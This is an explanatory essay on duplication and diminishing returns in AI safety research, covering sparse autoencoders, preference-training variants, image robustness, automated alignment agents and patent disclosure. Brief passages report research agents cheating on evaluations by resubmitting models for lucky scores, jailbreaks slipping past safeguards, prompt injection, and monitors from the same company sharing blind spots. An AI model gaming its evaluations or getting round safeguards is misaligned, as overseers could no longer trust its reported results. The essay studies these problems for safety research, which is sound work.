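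Economists call the third distortion creative destruction. In the model, an invention includes some new products and some that replace existing ones, such as engine parts redesigned to work with a new computer. In a typical version, only about 40% of the products in an invention are new, but the inventor earns profits on all of them. The inventor also expects to lose these profits to someone else eventually, which weakens the incentive the profits create but doesn't eliminate it.

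The last row depends on λ because a firm judges research by what the average researcher produces. If λ is 0.5, an extra researcher adds only half of that average to the total, so firms would do half as much research if they judged it by what an extra researcher adds.

To see how the distortions combine, Jones and Williams calculated the best level of research for several values of λ, using an interest rate of 7%. Firms in the model spend 6.6% of output on research in every case.

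| λ | φ that fits past growth | Best share of output | Best amount divided by actual amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 6.5% | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 11.1% | 1.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.59 | 14.4% | 2.17 |
| 1.00 | 0.46 | 17.0% | 2.55 |

φ falls as λ rises because each pair of values must fit the same history, in which research grew by about 3.5% a year while productivity growth stayed roughly constant. A higher λ means that stepping on toes explains less of this history, so fishing out must explain more. But φ stays well above 0 in every row, so in the economy as a whole, past ideas seem to help researchers more than they hinder them.

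Jones and Williams thought λ was probably at least 0.5, which would mean the economy does too little research. They set aside the economist Sam Kortum's much lower estimate of about 0.2, partly because it relied on patent counts, which change oddly over time. With λ at 0.2, the same version of the model would have slightly too much research. Jones and Williams also left out imitation and firms' difficulty in raising money, both of which probably reduce research further.

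They found too much research only when duplication was very strong and interest rates were high. High interest rates matter because the benefits to later researchers take years to arrive. In the version shown in the table, doubling the interest rate to 14% would remove almost all the shortfall at a λ of 0.5. At a λ of 0.25, the best amount of research would be only about half the actual amount.

### Why one field can differ from the whole economy

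Jones and Williams say they study applied research by profit-maximising firms, not basic science. The largest distortion in their model is that inventors capture only part of what users gain, which does not affect a charity that wants a safety result for its own sake. If inventors in the 1999 model captured everything users gain, research would rise to about 16% of output, which is more than the best level of 11% when λ is 0.5. A field whose funders already count the full value of its results could therefore have too many researchers, even if the economy as a whole has too few.

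A near deadline for safety research acts partly like a high interest rate, because later researchers have less time to build on earlier work. But, as in the race examples, it also makes each month saved more valuable. Which effect is larger depends on how much a particular result helps later work and how soon others would have found it.

Small fields can also grow much faster than research in general. At 3.5% a year, research spending takes about 40 years to quadruple, but a popular subfield might quadruple in two or three. Newcomers may then repeat work that others have finished but not yet published, so a value of λ estimated from the whole economy may be too high for the subfield. The 1999 paper gives no way to estimate λ for a single field.

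AI systems could make the growth even faster. Jones mentions that AI might assist or replace researchers in the longer term. If AI systems did the work of 400 researchers on the pool of 40 equally easy results, they would find nine tenths of the results in less than four months. After that, extra computing power would add little unless the discoveries opened up new questions. If the systems were copies of one model, they might also overlook the same results.

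Researchers can often move when a field becomes less productive, so the best number for one pool of results depends on what else they could work on. Suppose 40 researchers have spent a year on the 40 equally easy results, leaving 18 to find, and a second pool of 40 is untouched. Over the next year, they will find about 10 more results if they all stay, 19 if half of them move to the second pool, and 22 if they all move. Even if they all moved and spent the first six months learning new methods, they would find 13. In this example, the first pool has 40 researchers too many, although research as a whole might benefit from hiring more.

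## Sparse autoencoders as a case of parallel research

Sparse autoencoders are a popular interpretability tool, and we can compare the economic models with the history of research on them. Two groups introduced the method in autumn 2023, three large AI companies scaled it up in 2024, and researchers then tested whether it was useful.

When a language model processes text, each of its artificial neurons produces a number. These numbers are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One possible reason is that a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it represents each concept as a pattern across several neurons. Researchers call this superposition and call the patterns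 features.

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the model's activity as a longer list of features, with only a few active at once. It then tries to rebuild the original activity from that list. In the basic version, training minimises

rebuilding error + α × total strength of the active features,

where a higher α favours fewer and weaker features.

Suppose a model has two neurons and three features, A, B and C, whose patterns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). If both neurons produce 0.7, A and B at a strength of 0.7 each would explain the activity exactly, and so would C alone at a strength of 1. Training favours C because its strength is lower than the combined 1.4 of A and B. People or other language models then read the texts that activate C and try to work out what it means.

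### Who published what

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues) appeared in September 2023. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published their results on 4 October, at most five weeks later. Both groups used the basic sparse autoencoder method and found features that were easier to interpret than single neurons.

The teams applied sparse autoencoders to different parts of a model. Cunningham and colleagues, who worked outside the large companies, mainly studied the residual stream, which carries information from one layer to the next, in two small public models. Training an autoencoder took them less than an hour on one graphics processor. They had trouble applying the method to the layers that contain most of a model's neurons, because many of the autoencoder's features never became active.

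Anthropic's researchers studied a layer of this kind, with 512 neurons, in a model built for the purpose. They used 8 billion data points, at least 160 times as many as the other group, and reset features that had stopped responding. Their paper focuses on 4,096 features. Cunningham and colleagues released their code, and Anthropic released an online browser for its features and advice on training.

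Nobody yet knew whether the method would work on a large commercial model. On 21 May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reported that it had worked on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with 34 million features in the largest autoencoder. Sixteen days later, OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) announced 16 million features from GPT-4. The software developer Simon Willison, in his own *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, called the result similar to Anthropic's.

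OpenAI also improved the method. Its paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), used a design called TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero. A change to training eliminated almost all the features that never became active. OpenAI released its code and an online tool for viewing features.

The basic design makes active features look weaker than they are, and in 2024 Google DeepMind's researchers developed two other designs to fix this flaw. In August, the company released Gemma Scope, a large collection of trained autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. Anyone could download Gemma 2 and use the autoencoders to study its internal activity, which outsiders could not do with Claude or GPT-4.

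### What the dates show

The gaps between these papers suggest that coming first had little acceleration value. Suppose that having the method was worth $1 million a month to other researchers. If the groups worked independently and the later paper would have served just as well, Cunningham and colleagues' lead was worth at most $1.1 million, and Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was worth about $0.5 million.

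But the groups were not fully independent. Both 2023 papers responded to Anthropic's earlier work on superposition, and both cited a report on sparse autoencoders that Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted in 2022. Sharkey was also one of Cunningham's co-authors. Bricken and colleagues described the other group's work as independent, but Cunningham and colleagues had thanked Adam Jermyn, one of Anthropic's authors, for feedback on an earlier draft. They also thanked Leo Gao, later the first author of OpenAI's 2024 paper.

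People also moved between the groups. Cunningham and Callum McDougall co-wrote Anthropic's 2024 paper, and McDougall later worked on Google DeepMind's tests of the method.

Anthropic's plans were also publicly known. The blogger credwood wrote in *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability* that the company had been "teasing" this kind of research for a year, though it had so far published results only on toy models.

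Because of these connections, the gaps between publication dates could understate or overstate the time saved. If Anthropic hurried after seeing the other group's draft, it would otherwise have published later, so the draft saved more time than the dates suggest. If Anthropic already had its results and took a month to write them up, the other group's paper saved less. OpenAI can hardly have extracted 16 million features in the 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, but it may have changed the date of its own announcement.

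The dates also don't show how much the earlier work helped. If Sharkey's report brought both 2023 papers forward by six months, it was worth $6 million in this example, but the gap between the two papers would have been the same without it.

### Tests against simpler methods

Much of the early evidence for sparse autoencoders was that their features seemed meaningful and could rebuild most of a model's activity. In 2025, several groups tested whether sparse autoencoders were better than simpler methods at practical tasks.

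Researchers often compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes. To build a probe, they collect examples with and without the thing they want to detect, such as a request for help with a crime. They then find the weighted sum of the model's activity that best separates the two groups.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler classifiers on 113 classification tasks, including under difficult conditions where the researchers expected autoencoders to help. Autoencoders sometimes did better on single datasets, but adding them to a combination of other methods brought no consistent improvement. With so many tasks, one badly chosen task cannot explain the result. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers describe being repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong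 enough simple method.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task closer to AI safety. They tried to detect harmful requests even when users disguised them with jailbreaks, which are phrases meant to get round a model's safeguards. They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They expected a classifier based on a few meaningful features to do better on the new examples, because it would have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns.

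The linear probe did better instead, scoring 0.999 on the new examples, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Classifiers based on a single feature did much worse. Those that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of examples but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders also lost some of the relevant information, since a linear probe did worse on the activity they rebuilt than on the original.

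Autoencoders did help the researchers find a mistake in their data. One feature separated harmful from harmless requests by responding to question marks, since only the harmless set contained questions. Correcting such mistakes probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison may understate what autoencoders contributed. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar errors with simpler methods.

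Smith and colleagues gave basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority and turned to other topics, including model organisms of deception. They suspected that the field had "over-invested" in the method, though they did not call it useless. They also based this decision on other groups' failures to use autoencoders to control models or remove dangerous knowledge from them. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* had reported a more mixed result, in which strengthening features linked to refusal made a model harder to jailbreak but worse at ordinary tasks.

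The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the harmful-request test could not show whether autoencoders represent a model's concepts well. Even a perfect autoencoder might lose to a linear probe, because the probe learns exactly the distinction the examples contain. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features, for example by telling a classifier to ignore the ones related to gender. One of the post's authors replied that no single test had decided the matter. He argued that if autoencoders were as good as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find uses for them.

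### The method's standing in 2026

Later work has raised doubts about the measures that made autoencoders look successful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four designs on artificial activity built from 3,200 known features, some common and many rare. Three of the designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although the rebuilt activity accounted for 71% of the variation in the original. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

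They also trained autoencoders on real models while fixing some of the autoencoders' parts at random values or keeping them close to random starting points. If the standard measures show whether an autoencoder has learned a model's concepts, these restricted versions should score much worse on them.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the rebuilt activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
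| How well descriptions predict a feature's activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making precise changes to a model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The small differences mean that high scores on these measures are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses. They do not prove that the trained autoencoders learned nothing, because even the restricted versions could learn in the parts that remained free. In one version, each feature's pattern could turn by up to 37 degrees.

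*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies. One study compared ways of making a model answer in a chosen language. A simple method that directly adjusted the model's activity scored 84.5, while a version using an autoencoder scored 42.3. The two methods changed different layers of the model, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap.

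Some of the disagreement between studies comes from how researchers set up their tests. In one study, sparse autoencoders improved a model's recognition of a text's sentiment by 37 points with one wording of the prompt and by 3 with another. TopK's advantage may also depend on the setup. In a different artificial test, it recovered 98% of the known features when it kept 20 active at a time, but only 23% when it kept 50.

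Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend a linear probe when researchers already know what they want to detect. They find autoencoders more useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, or for asking many different questions with the same set of features. Researchers are still working on autoencoders, including new ways to train them, as in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026).

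### Repetition that was useful and repetition that was not

The 2023 papers look more like useful replication than wasteful duplication. The two groups exchanged comments before publishing and studied different parts of a model, and each could do something the other had not done. Cunningham and colleagues' experiments were also cheap.

The argument that parallel research was wasteful is stronger for the 2024 work. Anthropic and OpenAI separately showed, within 16 days of each other, that the method could produce millions of features from a large model, and outsiders could not use either company's autoencoders to examine the model they were trained on. But an autoencoder trained on Claude does not work on GPT-4, so a company that wants to study its own model has to repeat much of the work. The companies also tried different designs, and one company working alone might not have developed the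 TopK design.

These repeated successes were less reassuring than they seemed because the groups used similar measures. Their agreement could not reveal a problem that all the measures missed, just as copies of a single safety test all miss the same problems. The comparison with linear probes was more informative because it tested something different.

Failures by several groups can also provide more evidence than a failure by one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that autoencoders are better than simpler methods at some important task, and that a team would miss this advantage 40% of the time if it existed. One team's failure lowers the chance that autoencoders are better to 29%. Three independent failures lower it to 6%, but if the three teams always get the same result, their failures leave it at 29%. If the teams behave independently in half of all cases and identically in the other half,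 three failures lower it to 19%.

The real failures were probably between these extremes. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both Kantamneni and colleagues' study and Google DeepMind's, so the two were not independent. Apollo Research also found that linear probes were better than autoencoders at detecting deception. This is useful evidence from another organisation, but it involves the same kind of comparison. Anthropic's researchers, however, reported that autoencoders were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology.

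Even partly repeated tests can be worth paying for if they persuade researchers to switch to other work. Suppose 100 researchers, each costing $200,000 a year, are working on a method that will not succeed, and that their work elsewhere would be worth what it costs. Three tests costing $500,000 each would pay for themselves if they moved everyone to other work a month earlier.

This defence applies to the tests but not to the work that came before them. Kantamneni and colleagues' paper appeared about 17 months after Cunningham and colleagues', although linear probes were already familiar and needed little compute. Part of the delay was unavoidable, since a fair test needed good autoencoders for a capable model, and Google DeepMind's tests relied on Gemma Scope. Meanwhile, researchers produced a series of new designs and compared them largely by how accurately they could rebuild a model's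 activity with few features. Smith and colleagues recommended much less of this work and more study of why autoencoders fail at practical tasks.

Crowding therefore seems to best describe the period from early 2024 to early 2025. As in Dasgupta and Maskin's model, projects were probably too similar, and too few people asked whether the whole approach was better than a simple alternative. The evidence is not conclusive, because we do not know what these researchers would have done instead. They also did not know in 2024 how the tests would turn out, and a complete list of a model's concepts would have been extremely valuable for safety.

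Exhaustion fits the evidence less well. Interest fell at Google DeepMind, and the largest autoencoder grew from 131,072 features to 34 million in under eight months, so the easy gains from size may have run out quickly. But if easy results had simply run out, the early autoencoders should have been useful and later improvements smaller. Better tests suggested that the method had never done some of the things people hoped for. In Tandon's terms, these researchers may have chosen a line that was not fruitful, at least for detecting things they could already define. A different line, using autoencoders to discover unexpected things, may still have many results left, because each new model or dataset can contain something nobody has thought to look for.

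## Signs of exhaustion in other alignment subfields

When a subfield runs short of easy results, each equal step forward should take more researcher time or computing power than the last. Gains on a fixed test should shrink from year to year. New work may also rely more on old ideas because nobody has found better ones.

All of these signs can also appear when many results remain to be found. Suppose a tenth of the answers in a test's key are wrong, so that a perfect system would score only 90%. A rise from 80% to 85% looks small compared with an earlier rise from 50% to 70%, but each rise removes half of the avoidable errors that remained. An influx of novices can also lower output per head without results becoming harder to find. If 100 experienced researchers each produce one result a year, and 100 newcomers who each produce 0.4 join them, output per head falls by 30%.

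Companies that stop publishing make a field look less productive than it is. The problem a subfield studies may also get harder as AI models improve, so a failure rate that stays constant from one model to the next can hide a good deal of progress. Researchers can also make a field look more productive than it is by tuning their methods to a public test, which can raise their scores without teaching them anything new. Crowding lowers output per researcher much as fishing out does, so a decline in a popular subfield may come from both.

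### Training on human preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people first compare pairs of answers. A separate model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The language model then learns to give answers with high predicted ratings, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour. The approach dates from 2017, and researchers used it to train language models to follow instructions in 2022.

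Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, needs no separate model to predict ratings. It gives each answer a score based on how much training has changed the answer's probability:

score = β × ln(probability now ÷ probability before training).

A higher β keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. Training minimises the loss ln(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, d rises from 0 to 0.14 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63.

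Dozens of variants of DPO followed. SimPO drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for the length of the answer, while KTO can learn from single answers marked good or bad. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) examined 33 methods for learning from preferences, 23 of them from 2024, and reduced their formulas to a standard form where possible. Nine methods had the same form as DPO. In total, 25 methods reduced to 14 distinct forms, and the other eight did not fit the scheme.

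Methods with the same form would rank answers identically if training worked perfectly, but they may perform differently in practice. Gaikwad puts SimPO in the same class as a variant called ORPO, but Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found them at opposite ends of a ranking. ORPO also trains the model to imitate the preferred answers, which may explain part of the gap.

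Li trained a small language model on school maths problems using DPO and 19 variants, five times each. DPO solved 49.8% of the test problems on average. ORPO came first with 53.9%, but after allowing for the number of comparisons, Li could not rule out luck. The only clear difference was that SimPO did worse, at 38.2%. Li says that five runs were enough to detect a difference of 1 percentage point, but ORPO's lead of 4 points was not statistically significant, so the experiment can hardly have been that sensitive, and some variants may well bring modest gains.

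Li also used each variant's published settings without adjusting them. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method, and found that after this tuning all the methods "perform similarly or worse than DPO". However, methods that compare two answers did better than methods that judge each answer separately. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), different variants did best on different tests.

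Changing DPO's formula therefore seems to have yielded little after 2023. There may never have been much to find. If the easy results had simply run out, several good ones would normally have come first, but the original was about as good as anything that followed. Researchers could not easily see this, because each new paper used its own models, data and tests. Trying a variant was also cheap, as Li's roughly 240 training runs cost about $705 in total, or $3 each. As with sparse autoencoders, careful comparisons came only after many teams had joined in.

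Other changes to preference training and related methods still bring gains. Li's small model solved 9 percentage points more of the problems when trained by reinforcement learning on answers it generated during training than when trained with DPO. But on harder competition problems, the best and worst of five methods were only half a point apart. Rankings also changed with model size, and SimPO beat DPO by 2 points in a model nearly five times larger. To find out whether this line of work is exhausted, a team would need to test it on large models, and on safety as well as maths and helpfulness.

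### Altered images

Research on image robustness is older and has a better benchmark. In 2013, researchers reported that an AI system can misclassify a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate such altered pictures and train the system to classify them correctly. The public leaderboard RobustBench compares defences on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. In its best-known test, an attacker may change each colour value in a picture by up to about 3% of the full range.

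A well-known defence from 2017 classifies about 44% of the altered pictures correctly. The best score reached about 66% in 2020 and 71% in 2023, so the gain fell from roughly 7 points a year to less than 2. The leading system of 2020 used about 500,000 extra training pictures, while the leading systems of 2023 used 50 million artificial ones.

This looks like fishing out, but part of the extra effort was unnecessary. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness grows with system size and the amount of data. They found that earlier teams had used their computing power inefficiently, and they beat the previous record with 20% less training computation. Their best system was larger and reached 74%.

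Bartoldson and colleagues also predicted that scores would level off at about 90%. People do no better, because some of the permitted changes alter what a picture appears to show. If 90% is the real ceiling, defences removed about 20% of the fixable errors each year from 2017 to 2020, 8% a year from 2020 to 2023, and 16% in 2024. A better understanding of the problem partly reversed the slowdown. The best systems of 2024 still misclassified about a quarter of the altered pictures, and Bartoldson's team considered it impractical to go much further by adding computing power alone.

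The same weakness has since become a problem in language models, where adding a string of odd characters to a harmful request can get it past the safeguards. A subfield that is making slower progress on its original test may therefore still have useful work elsewhere.

### Has output kept pace with headcount?

Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that technical AI safety had about 600 full-time-equivalent researchers, twice his figure for 2022, which is growth of about 26% a year. If output per researcher had stayed the same, the field should have produced about twice as much in 2025 as in 2022.

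No count of output is good enough to check this. Correcting the errors in Delaney and colleagues' count of company papers raised the total by 31%, a bigger increase than a year's growth in the number of researchers.

The headcount is not much more reliable, because it depends on who counts as a safety researcher. In 2026 Anthropic moved roughly 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy. That number is equal to a quarter of McAleese's total, and another analyst could reasonably include all of them or none. Many university researchers work on robustness or privacy without calling it AI safety. These figures support the claim that the field has grown quickly, but they don't show whether its researchers have become less productive. Headcounts will become even less informative as AI systems do more of the work.

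### New failures and cheaper search

New AI models can add to the supply of unsolved problems by failing in new ways. Few people had reason to study how AI agents break out of test environments until agents could do it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) points out that some failures still have no tests, either because they are new or because they seemed too minor in weaker models to be worth measuring. But a new model does not necessarily reopen every old problem, since the same paper found that fixes developed on small models still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

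Chen and colleagues mainly studied whether AI agents could do the search themselves. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had already described an agent that reduces safety failures automatically. Chen's team chose ten failures that public tests can measure, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It could also see what the other four had tried.

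Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result each method closed on three to five tests. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 50% of the gap on two tests and nothing on a third scored zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten failures, the best methods improved results on a further test that the agents never saw.

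For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. At $4 an hour each in model fees, five agents working that long would cost about $130, excluding the cost of training the small models. Eight hours of one researcher's time at $150 an hour would cost $1,200.

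The comparison favored the agents, because the human researchers had to submit an idea without testing and improving it. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 attempts, which makes it too high. If scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 150 equally good methods would score about 8 points too high, and the best of four human ideas about 3 points too high. Luck of that size cannot explain the largest differences, such as the one on deception, where Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%.

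The best human idea and the best automated method against deception nevertheless differed mainly in their details. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. The agents' advantage may have come largely from refining ideas many times. When refinement takes little effort, a pool of ideas can be worth searching again after human researchers have found the main ones, although it may also run out sooner.

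The agents soon ran into diminishing returns too. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues gave 12 agents a week to reduce ten kinds of failure at once in a much larger model, and gave another 12 the same task with a second model. The table shows the best score so far. A score of 100 would mean closing the whole gap on every failure.

| Time | Model with 32 billion parameters | Model with 72 billion parameters |
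|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 11.2 | 4.2 |
| 1 day | 17.1 | 20.2 |
| 3 days | 18.3 | 38.7 |
| 7 days | 21.6 | 38.7 |

After the third day, the agents working on the larger model submitted another 112 versions without improving on their best acceptable one. Versions that scored higher failed one of the checks because they refused too many harmless requests. The agents may have run out of acceptable fixes rather than ways to raise the score.

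How much the small models seemed to improve also depended on the test. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, a typical method lowered the danger score in a separate simulated test from 8.7 to 2.5, and the best method lowered it only slightly further, to 2.1. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether there was nothing more to learn from the original tests, the small models could not become much safer, or progress was slow.

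The choice of training objective mattered much more in their sycophancy experiments than the choice of DPO variant did in Li's maths test. Agents that could only train the model to imitate examples closed at most 6% of the gap, whatever data they used. When they could also train it to match the output of a frozen copy of itself, they closed 18.7%, and with no such restrictions they closed 26.4%. These were single runs on one model, but they suggest that larger changes to the objective can still improve results after small changes to DPO have stopped helping.

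All of this applies to failures researchers can already measure. The agents could not make progress on a danger that had no test, and passing a test does not prove that a model will behave well in use. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) predicts that designing good tests will become the main constraint on alignment research. If so, the pool available to automated researchers will refill only as fast as people can turn new worries into reliable measurements.

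### Would many copies search the same places?

Copies of one model share the same training, so they may favour the same ideas. Wen and colleagues saw this in April 2026, when nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. When the copies weren't told to start in different places, they quickly settled on a few approaches. Giving each copy its own direction produced faster progress and a better final result.

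Wen and colleagues sorted the agents' ideas into 11 families. Nine agents choosing among 11 families at random would cover about six of them on average, while a coordinator could assign each agent a different family and cover nine. If the agents favoured the same families, they would cover fewer than six.

Over five days, the agents still recovered 97% of the performance that the strong model lost by learning from a weaker one, compared with 23% for two human researchers who spent seven days adjusting existing methods. But when the team tried one of the better ideas on a much larger commercial model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Agents that search within the same small experiment may all find methods that work only there.

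Chen and colleagues also found strong overlap. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own corrected answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference training, mostly DPO, which was already three years old. But more variety did not bring better results here. Starting five agents from five different human ideas did not help, and failures with a wider range of proposed methods did not show more progress. When Chen and colleagues required unusual ideas, the winning method did much better than usual in simulated conversations about power seeking and worse in those about sycophancy.

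The two studies differ in their models, tasks and literature reviews, any of which could explain the disagreement. Concentrating on one approach does little harm if the approach is good and the agents can still improve it, but it wastes effort if the approach is a dead end, which a team of identical agents may be slow to notice.

Shared mistakes are a more serious danger than shared ideas. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. The British government's AI Security Institute says that shared training may make AI researchers' results more correlated than those of human researchers. If so, agreement among a hundred agents could be weak evidence that a result is correct.

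The checks on the agents may have had the same weakness. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score. None of the reported methods came from those attempts. But the team used other Claude models to look for cheating, and models from the same company tend to miss the same things.

Agents can avoid exact repeats if they know what others have tried. Chen and colleagues' agents shared a record of every method, but agents at competing companies would normally not share one. *MACC* (Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima, 2026) argues that large numbers of AI agents could then repeat the same experiments and waste a great deal of computing power. At the $3 an hour that Li paid for a graphics processor, repeating 150 half-hour training runs would cost about $225. Repeating one of the week-long searches, which gave 12 agents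 eight processors each, would cost about $48,000.

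## Disclosure, joint research and outside funding

If competing companies shared a record of what they had already tried, they could avoid paying for the same search twice. Few will share one unprompted, because the benefit goes mostly to its readers. A similar problem existed in American patent law, and a change to the law in 2000 let economists measure how earlier disclosure affects duplication.

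### Publishing patent applications sooner

The US patent office used to publish an application only when it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. It never published applications that it rejected or that inventors withdrew. For applications filed on or after 29 November 2000, the American Inventors Protection Act made publication after 18 months the default, though inventors who do not seek protection abroad can opt out. Congress wanted earlier publication to reduce duplicated research, but 26 Nobel laureates warned the Senate that it would stifle invention.

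Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020), in *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*, counted how often each patent later blocked somebody else's application. A patent blocks an application when an examiner cites it to reject a claim as not new or as obvious to anyone who knew the patent. If inventors read applications sooner and avoid what others have already claimed, patents filed after the change should block fewer later applications.

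They tested this with three comparisons. The first used 17,382 patents that inventors filed within a month before or after the change without seeking protection abroad. The second used inventions patented in both the United States and Europe. The European office already published applications after 18 months, so the change sped up publication of only the American versions. The third compared patents filed only in the United States with patents also filed abroad, which a foreign office would have published early anyway.

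| Comparison | Fall in blocking by American examiners | Fall in blocking by European examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Filed just before or just after the change | 9.9% to 13.3% | 5.4% to 10.2% |
| American and European versions of one invention | No data | 7.2% to 7.3% |
| Filed only in the US or also abroad | 3.7% to 4.5% | 2.9% to 4.0% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 2.9% to 14.3%, but the higher figure is in logarithms and corresponds to 13.3%. The third comparison probably understates the effect, because patents that were also filed abroad blocked fewer applications after the change as well. Patents whose owners opted out showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that publication caused the fall.

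Blocked claims could fall without any drop in duplicated research. An inventor who reads a rival's application may already have done the same work and decide not to file. In that case, the law saves only the time of lawyers, inventors and examiners, which Lück and colleagues put at millions of hours over about nine years. If inventors instead moved 5% to 10% of their research to something new, the gain would be billions of dollars a year. Lück and colleagues think the actual effect lies between these two cases. They saw no fall in research spending, so the laureates' fear does not seem to have come true overall.

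In *Patent Publication and Innovation*, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022) measured how much American patents overlap with those that other firms filed 19 to 36 months later. They compared patents' technical classifications, much as Bloom and colleagues compared firms. After the law changed, overlap fell by 2.1% among very similar patents (the 95th percentile) and rose by 12.0% at the median. Inventors seem to have moved away from their closest rivals' work and borrowed more from less similar work. The law also made some firms' patents public about 16 months sooner than other firms', and those firms increased their research spending by 4%.

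The law also had costs. Hegde and colleagues found that inventors afterwards patented less original and less valuable ideas. *The innovation consequences of mandatory patent disclosures* (Kim and Valentine, 2021) found that firms innovated more when their rivals had to reveal more, but less when they had to do so themselves. A company could therefore reasonably support an industry-wide disclosure rule while refusing to disclose before its rivals do.

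### What safety researchers could disclose

An 18-month delay would be far too long for AI safety, where competing teams published sparse autoencoder results only weeks apart. A rule that applies only to finished work cannot prevent duplication between teams that finish at almost the same time.

A register of projects in progress could show teams what others are working on. Each team would record its question and general method when it started, and the register might hide the entry from other teams for a few months, as the Protein Data Bank hides new structures. The entries would also show how often teams work on the same thing, which the field lacks evidence on. But a team might register a project just to keep others away, or hurry because it saw a rival's entry. A register could also discourage useful second attempts, so funders would need to treat an entry as information rather than as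 a claim to the topic.

Getting companies to disclose failed attempts is harder. Suppose a method has a 20% chance of working, and testing it costs $1 million. If five companies each test it in secret and it fails, they spend $5 million on a result the first company could have shared after spending $1 million. Reporting the failure would save the other four companies $4 million. Because the method has an 80% chance of failing, the expected saving before the first test is $3.2 million. But the first company gains almost nothing from writing the report, and it may prefer that its competitors waste their money.

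A report of failure also needs enough detail to show whether the method or the team was at fault. If a method has a 20% chance of being sound, and teams fail to get a sound method to work 40% of the time, one failure lowers that chance only to 9%. Funders are well placed to require such reports because they can make the last payment of a grant depend on them.

Publishing a result does not ensure that the right people read it. *Patents and Knowledge Diffusion* (Baruffaldi and Simeth, 2020) found that the patent law increased the flow of information, but mainly within the areas inventors already followed. Hegde and colleagues found wider borrowing, which fits poorly with this result, and the two papers measure diffusion differently. For safety research, the first finding suggests that a searchable summary of what teams have tried may be more useful than another hundred separate papers.

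Companies could also share what other researchers need for their work. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that any company releasing a leading AI model should also release a small open version within one to three months. The small model would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, learn from the same data and then learn to imitate the large one. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an 8-billion-parameter model would cost about $93,000 to produce. Outside teams could then develop safety methods on the small model, and the company could apply them to the large one.

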